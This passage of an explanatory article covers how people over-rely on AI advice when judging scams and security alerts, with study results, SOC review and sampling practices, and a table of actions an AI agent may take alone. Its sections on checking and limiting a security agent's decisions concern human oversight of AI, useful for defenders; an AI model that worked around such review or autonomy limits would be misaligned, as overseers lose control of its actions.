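Whether the assistant labels the text a scam or safe, he should leave the link alone and look for the payment in the bank's app, which he installed long ago. If he finds it, or isn't sure the app would show it, he should ring the number on his card. Even if the assistant labels the text a scam, he shouldn't delete it and forget about it, because a thief may really be taking £840 from his account. A false alarm about a courier's fee might delay a parcel, but one about this text could cost him the money.

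Checking the app takes about a minute, so the quickest safe way to handle this text is to do that without asking the assistant. The assistant is more useful if he can't find the list of pending payments, or if a message comes from somebody he has no trusted way to contact, such as a new landlord.

### What gets people to check

Warnings are the easiest measure to add, but they have the weakest evidence behind them, according to Blanchard and colleagues. In one randomised trial they reviewed, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who didn't see it. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, helping people spot errors in three kinds of task. A security version might read "this assistant can't see who registered the domain", but none of the experiments listed in the review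 concerned security.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three measures for reducing over-reliance on a model's advice. Its 400 participants answered difficult logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer urging them to verify the advice, some saw highlighting on words the model was unsure about, and others got advice that implied an answer without stating it. The measures reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on the model in general, so they also rejected good advice. The disclaimer was the only measure that helped people tell good advice from bad, and it did so only on the logic questions.

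Explanations and sources have different effects. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people AI answers to factual questions that most people get wrong. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was wrong | Agreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| An explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
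| Clickable sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Both | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Sources moved people in the right direction both times, but 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

People check more when checking is easy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which the evidence was easy to open. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none, though being asked to check facts presumably encouraged them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took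 less effort than solving the problem alone.

A third approach makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* concludes that, for one-off decisions, this works more reliably than explanations. In an experiment in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong. But they tended to find the most effective measures frustrating.

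Asking people to think first has also failed. Three versions of this approach did not reduce bias among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In a more complex writing task, reported in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people found it too much effort to write their own response first, and relied on the AI more when they weren't required to write one. Sorting a reported email is a short decision like those in the successful experiments, so thinking first may suit triage better than it suits long investigations.

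Security researchers have mostly tested whether AI help works, and much less often which safeguards catch its mistakes. In a small study in *PiMRef* (2025), people who had a detection tool's explanations judged ten emails more accurately than a control group and about 13 seconds faster per email. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), analysts who used an assistant to investigate alerts sometimes made a worse decision after accepting a suggestion. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have examined how displays of an AI's confidence affect which alerts analysts escalate.

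### Checks for a security team

In a SOC, the software can hide the AI's verdict until the analyst has recorded their own. The best evidence for doing this comes from Bono's trial, in which false "harmless" verdicts misled the analysts who could see them. But Bono didn't test having analysts decide first and see the verdict afterwards.

*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models that sequence and assumes that an AI's recommendation sways only people who see it before making up their minds. The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* casts doubt on this. Its experts made their own estimates first, but on average they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, whether or not that improved the estimate. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. Moving halfway can be sensible when estimating a number, because the average of two estimates is often better than either.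 But a verdict of "malicious" or "harmless" has no midpoint, so a team could keep the analyst's first verdict on record and refer any disagreement with the AI to a colleague.

Sampling the cases that an agent closes unseen, as Sophos does, works only if the sample is large enough. If a share *m* of the closed cases is malicious, then for a sample of *n* cases:

chance that the sample contains no malicious case = (1 − *m*)^*n*

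In the earlier example based on Bono's trial, the agent wrongly closed 24 malicious emails out of 882, or 2.7%. A 5% sample of 44 emails would contain none of the 24 about 30% of the time, so one clean sample is weak evidence. The team would need about 300 correctly closed cases in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, assuming the reviewers never overlook an attack.

When reviewers check cases the AI has closed, those cases should appear unmarked in their normal queue, or the reviewers will expect them to be harmless. Senior staff may not be the best reviewers. In Bono's trial, analysts with no more than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did, probably because they handle more reported phishing in their daily work.

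Random samples contain few real attacks, so a team can also plant some. Bono took a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, changed the agent's verdict to "harmless" and attached the reasons the agent had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. A team could easily do the same with old incidents, after disabling the links, and count how many its analysts catch. Somebody outside the shift should keep a list of the planted incidents, so that nobody launches a real response to a test.

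Planted cases would also give analysts quick feedback, and in experiments by Jones and colleagues, quick feedback made people rely less on a bad adviser. But Bono used planted cases only to measure mistakes and did not test whether planting them regularly would reduce those mistakes.

### Linking claims to evidence

An AI's report is easier to check if every claim links to the log line or lookup behind it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), based on 14 months in a university SOC, shows how much this matters to analysts. For the last four months, experienced analysts could use an AI companion that searched logs, looked up addresses and drafted reports. They hardly used it for the first four weeks. The researchers then added a screenshot of the page behind each lookup, taken by separate software so the language model could not make it up. By the last four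 weeks, analysts were using the companion on 48% of tickets.

The researchers examined 108 of these tickets in detail. In one, the companion listed a suspicious domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst caught this by asking where the domain had come from. In another, the companion reported malware on a computer because the alert's reference notes linked to a sample of that malware. It had looked up the sample in a real database, but nothing connected the sample to the computer. A link shows only that a record exists, so the analyst still has to read the record and decide whether it supports the claim.

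Banstola and colleagues argue that the analysts weren't trusting the companion blindly, because they reused its text on 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. However, of the 36 verdicts the analysts changed, they made 34 less serious. The published counts also imply that they accepted all 38 of the companion's "benign" verdicts. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so we can't tell whether any of the 38 was an attack. This matters because analysts in Bono's trial tended to accept false "harmless" verdicts.

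### What an agent may do alone

The companion could read the SOC's systems but not change them, so a failed run wasted an investigation and did no other damage. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* finds that the evidence doesn't yet support full autonomy for security-critical decisions, and describes schemes that match human oversight to how critical the task is. A cautious team might divide the work like this:

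| Action | May the agent do it alone? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs and look up addresses | Yes | Read-only access |
| Draft a report | Yes | An analyst checks and signs it |
| Escalate an alert | Yes | The team watches for floods of false alarms |
| Close an alert | Only some types | Regular samples show few misses |
| Lock an ordinary user's account | Only when nobody is on shift | Staff can quickly undo it |
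| Disconnect a server | No | A person approves it |

Under these limits, an intruder can do a lot of damage while the agent waits for someone to wake up and approve an action. This is an argument for letting the agent lock an account at night without approval, since a mistake would inconvenience one employee until morning.

### What pasted evidence gives away

A forwarded email may contain a whole thread, colleagues' addresses and the names of internal mail servers. A log can reveal usernames, computer names and internal network addresses, and sometimes a password someone typed into the wrong box. The log also shows what the organisation records, and so what it might miss. Banstola and colleagues withheld their companion's instructions because publishing them would have revealed the SOC's blind spots.

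Analysts can replace real names with consistent labels, such as "user A" and "server B", so the assistant can still follow what happened. They shouldn't relabel the attacker's domain, because a single altered letter in it may be the best evidence.

The type of account affects what happens to the material. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. This is the default on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and opting out covers only new conversations (OpenAI, *What if I want to keep my history on*). OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes (OpenAI, *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*). By default, it doesn't train on material from its Business and Enterprise plans or its API.

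On Anthropic's consumer plans, a deleted chat disappears from the user's history immediately and from the company's storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. If users let Anthropic train on their chats, it keeps the data for up to five years. Separate terms cover its commercial products. Opting out of training doesn't stop either company from receiving and storing what users paste. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in 2023 against putting sensitive information into public chatbots. A SOC can avoid sending data to an outside company by running a model on its own computers, as Banstola and colleagues did.

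An organisation that lets staff use a chatbot also needs to tell them which documents they may put into it, because even security officials can get this wrong. In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The files were not classified but were marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off security alerts and a departmental review, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. CISA said that Gottumukkala had permission for "short-term and limited" use. In a letter the following week, Senator Grassley (2026) asked what guidance Gottumukkala had received and whether anybody had asked OpenAI to remove the files.

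### When to call a person

Some problems need somebody with the authority to stop a payment, disconnect a network or plan for a victim's safety.

| Situation | Whom to contact first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Money or card details have gone to a fraudster | The bank's fraud team, on the number on the card | It may be able to stop the payment or block the card |
| An intruder is still in a company's systems | The security team, or an incident response firm, which the company's insurer may provide | It can contain the intruder and preserve evidence |
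| An abusive partner may have access | A domestic abuse service, from a device the partner can't reach | It can plan for the partner's reaction before anything changes |
| Somebody has stolen personal data from an organisation | Its data protection officer or a lawyer | The organisation may have a legal duty to report the theft |

Staff should discuss a break-in by phone, because the intruder may be reading their email. In the UK, an organisation normally has 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anybody at risk. An assistant can turn rough notes into a list of times, amounts and affected accounts, but nobody should delay the first call to prepare one. Fraud victims should beware of anyone who offers to recover their money for an upfront fee, which is a common second scam.

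### When the alternative is no help

Many people have no security team or knowledgeable relative, so it would be unfair to judge an assistant against an expert they couldn't have called. *When is using AI the rational choice?* argues that AI should be compared with what people would do without it, and the experiment by Si and colleagues shows how much the choice of comparison matters.

| Help | Correct judgements when ChatGPT was right | Correct judgements when ChatGPT was wrong |
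|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

If the model is right about a share *a* of claims, people who read its explanations should judge this share correctly:

accuracy = 0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*)

Using the two rates from another row gives the accuracy for that kind of help. On these figures, the explanations beat no help if the model is right more than about 35% of the time, but it has to be right about 70% of the time to beat the Wikipedia passages. The model in the experiment was right 78% of the time, and its explanations took one minute per claim to read, compared with two and a half for the passages. Each group had only 16 people, and the calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly, even though one kind can lead to an emptied bank account. Even so, a mediocre assistant can be much better than no help but still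 worse than a good source.

Scam research offers some support. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) found that people under 25 were especially bad at recognising job scams. Those with AI help did better than those without it, but rated the help lower than older people did.

A capable model doesn't guarantee a better decision, however. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using their usual resources. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, but the trial shows how much worse people using a model can do than the model alone. Kim and colleagues, whose tests found that GPT-5.5 nearly always gave good security advice, also point out that other people can correct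 a bad answer on a public forum, whereas nobody but the user sees a chatbot's answer.

The man with the bank text does have better help, because his bank has a fraud team and he can call the number on his card. A woman whose online boyfriend has told her to keep the romance secret may have nobody she is willing to ask. An assistant that asks her whether he has mentioned money may be her only source of a second opinion.
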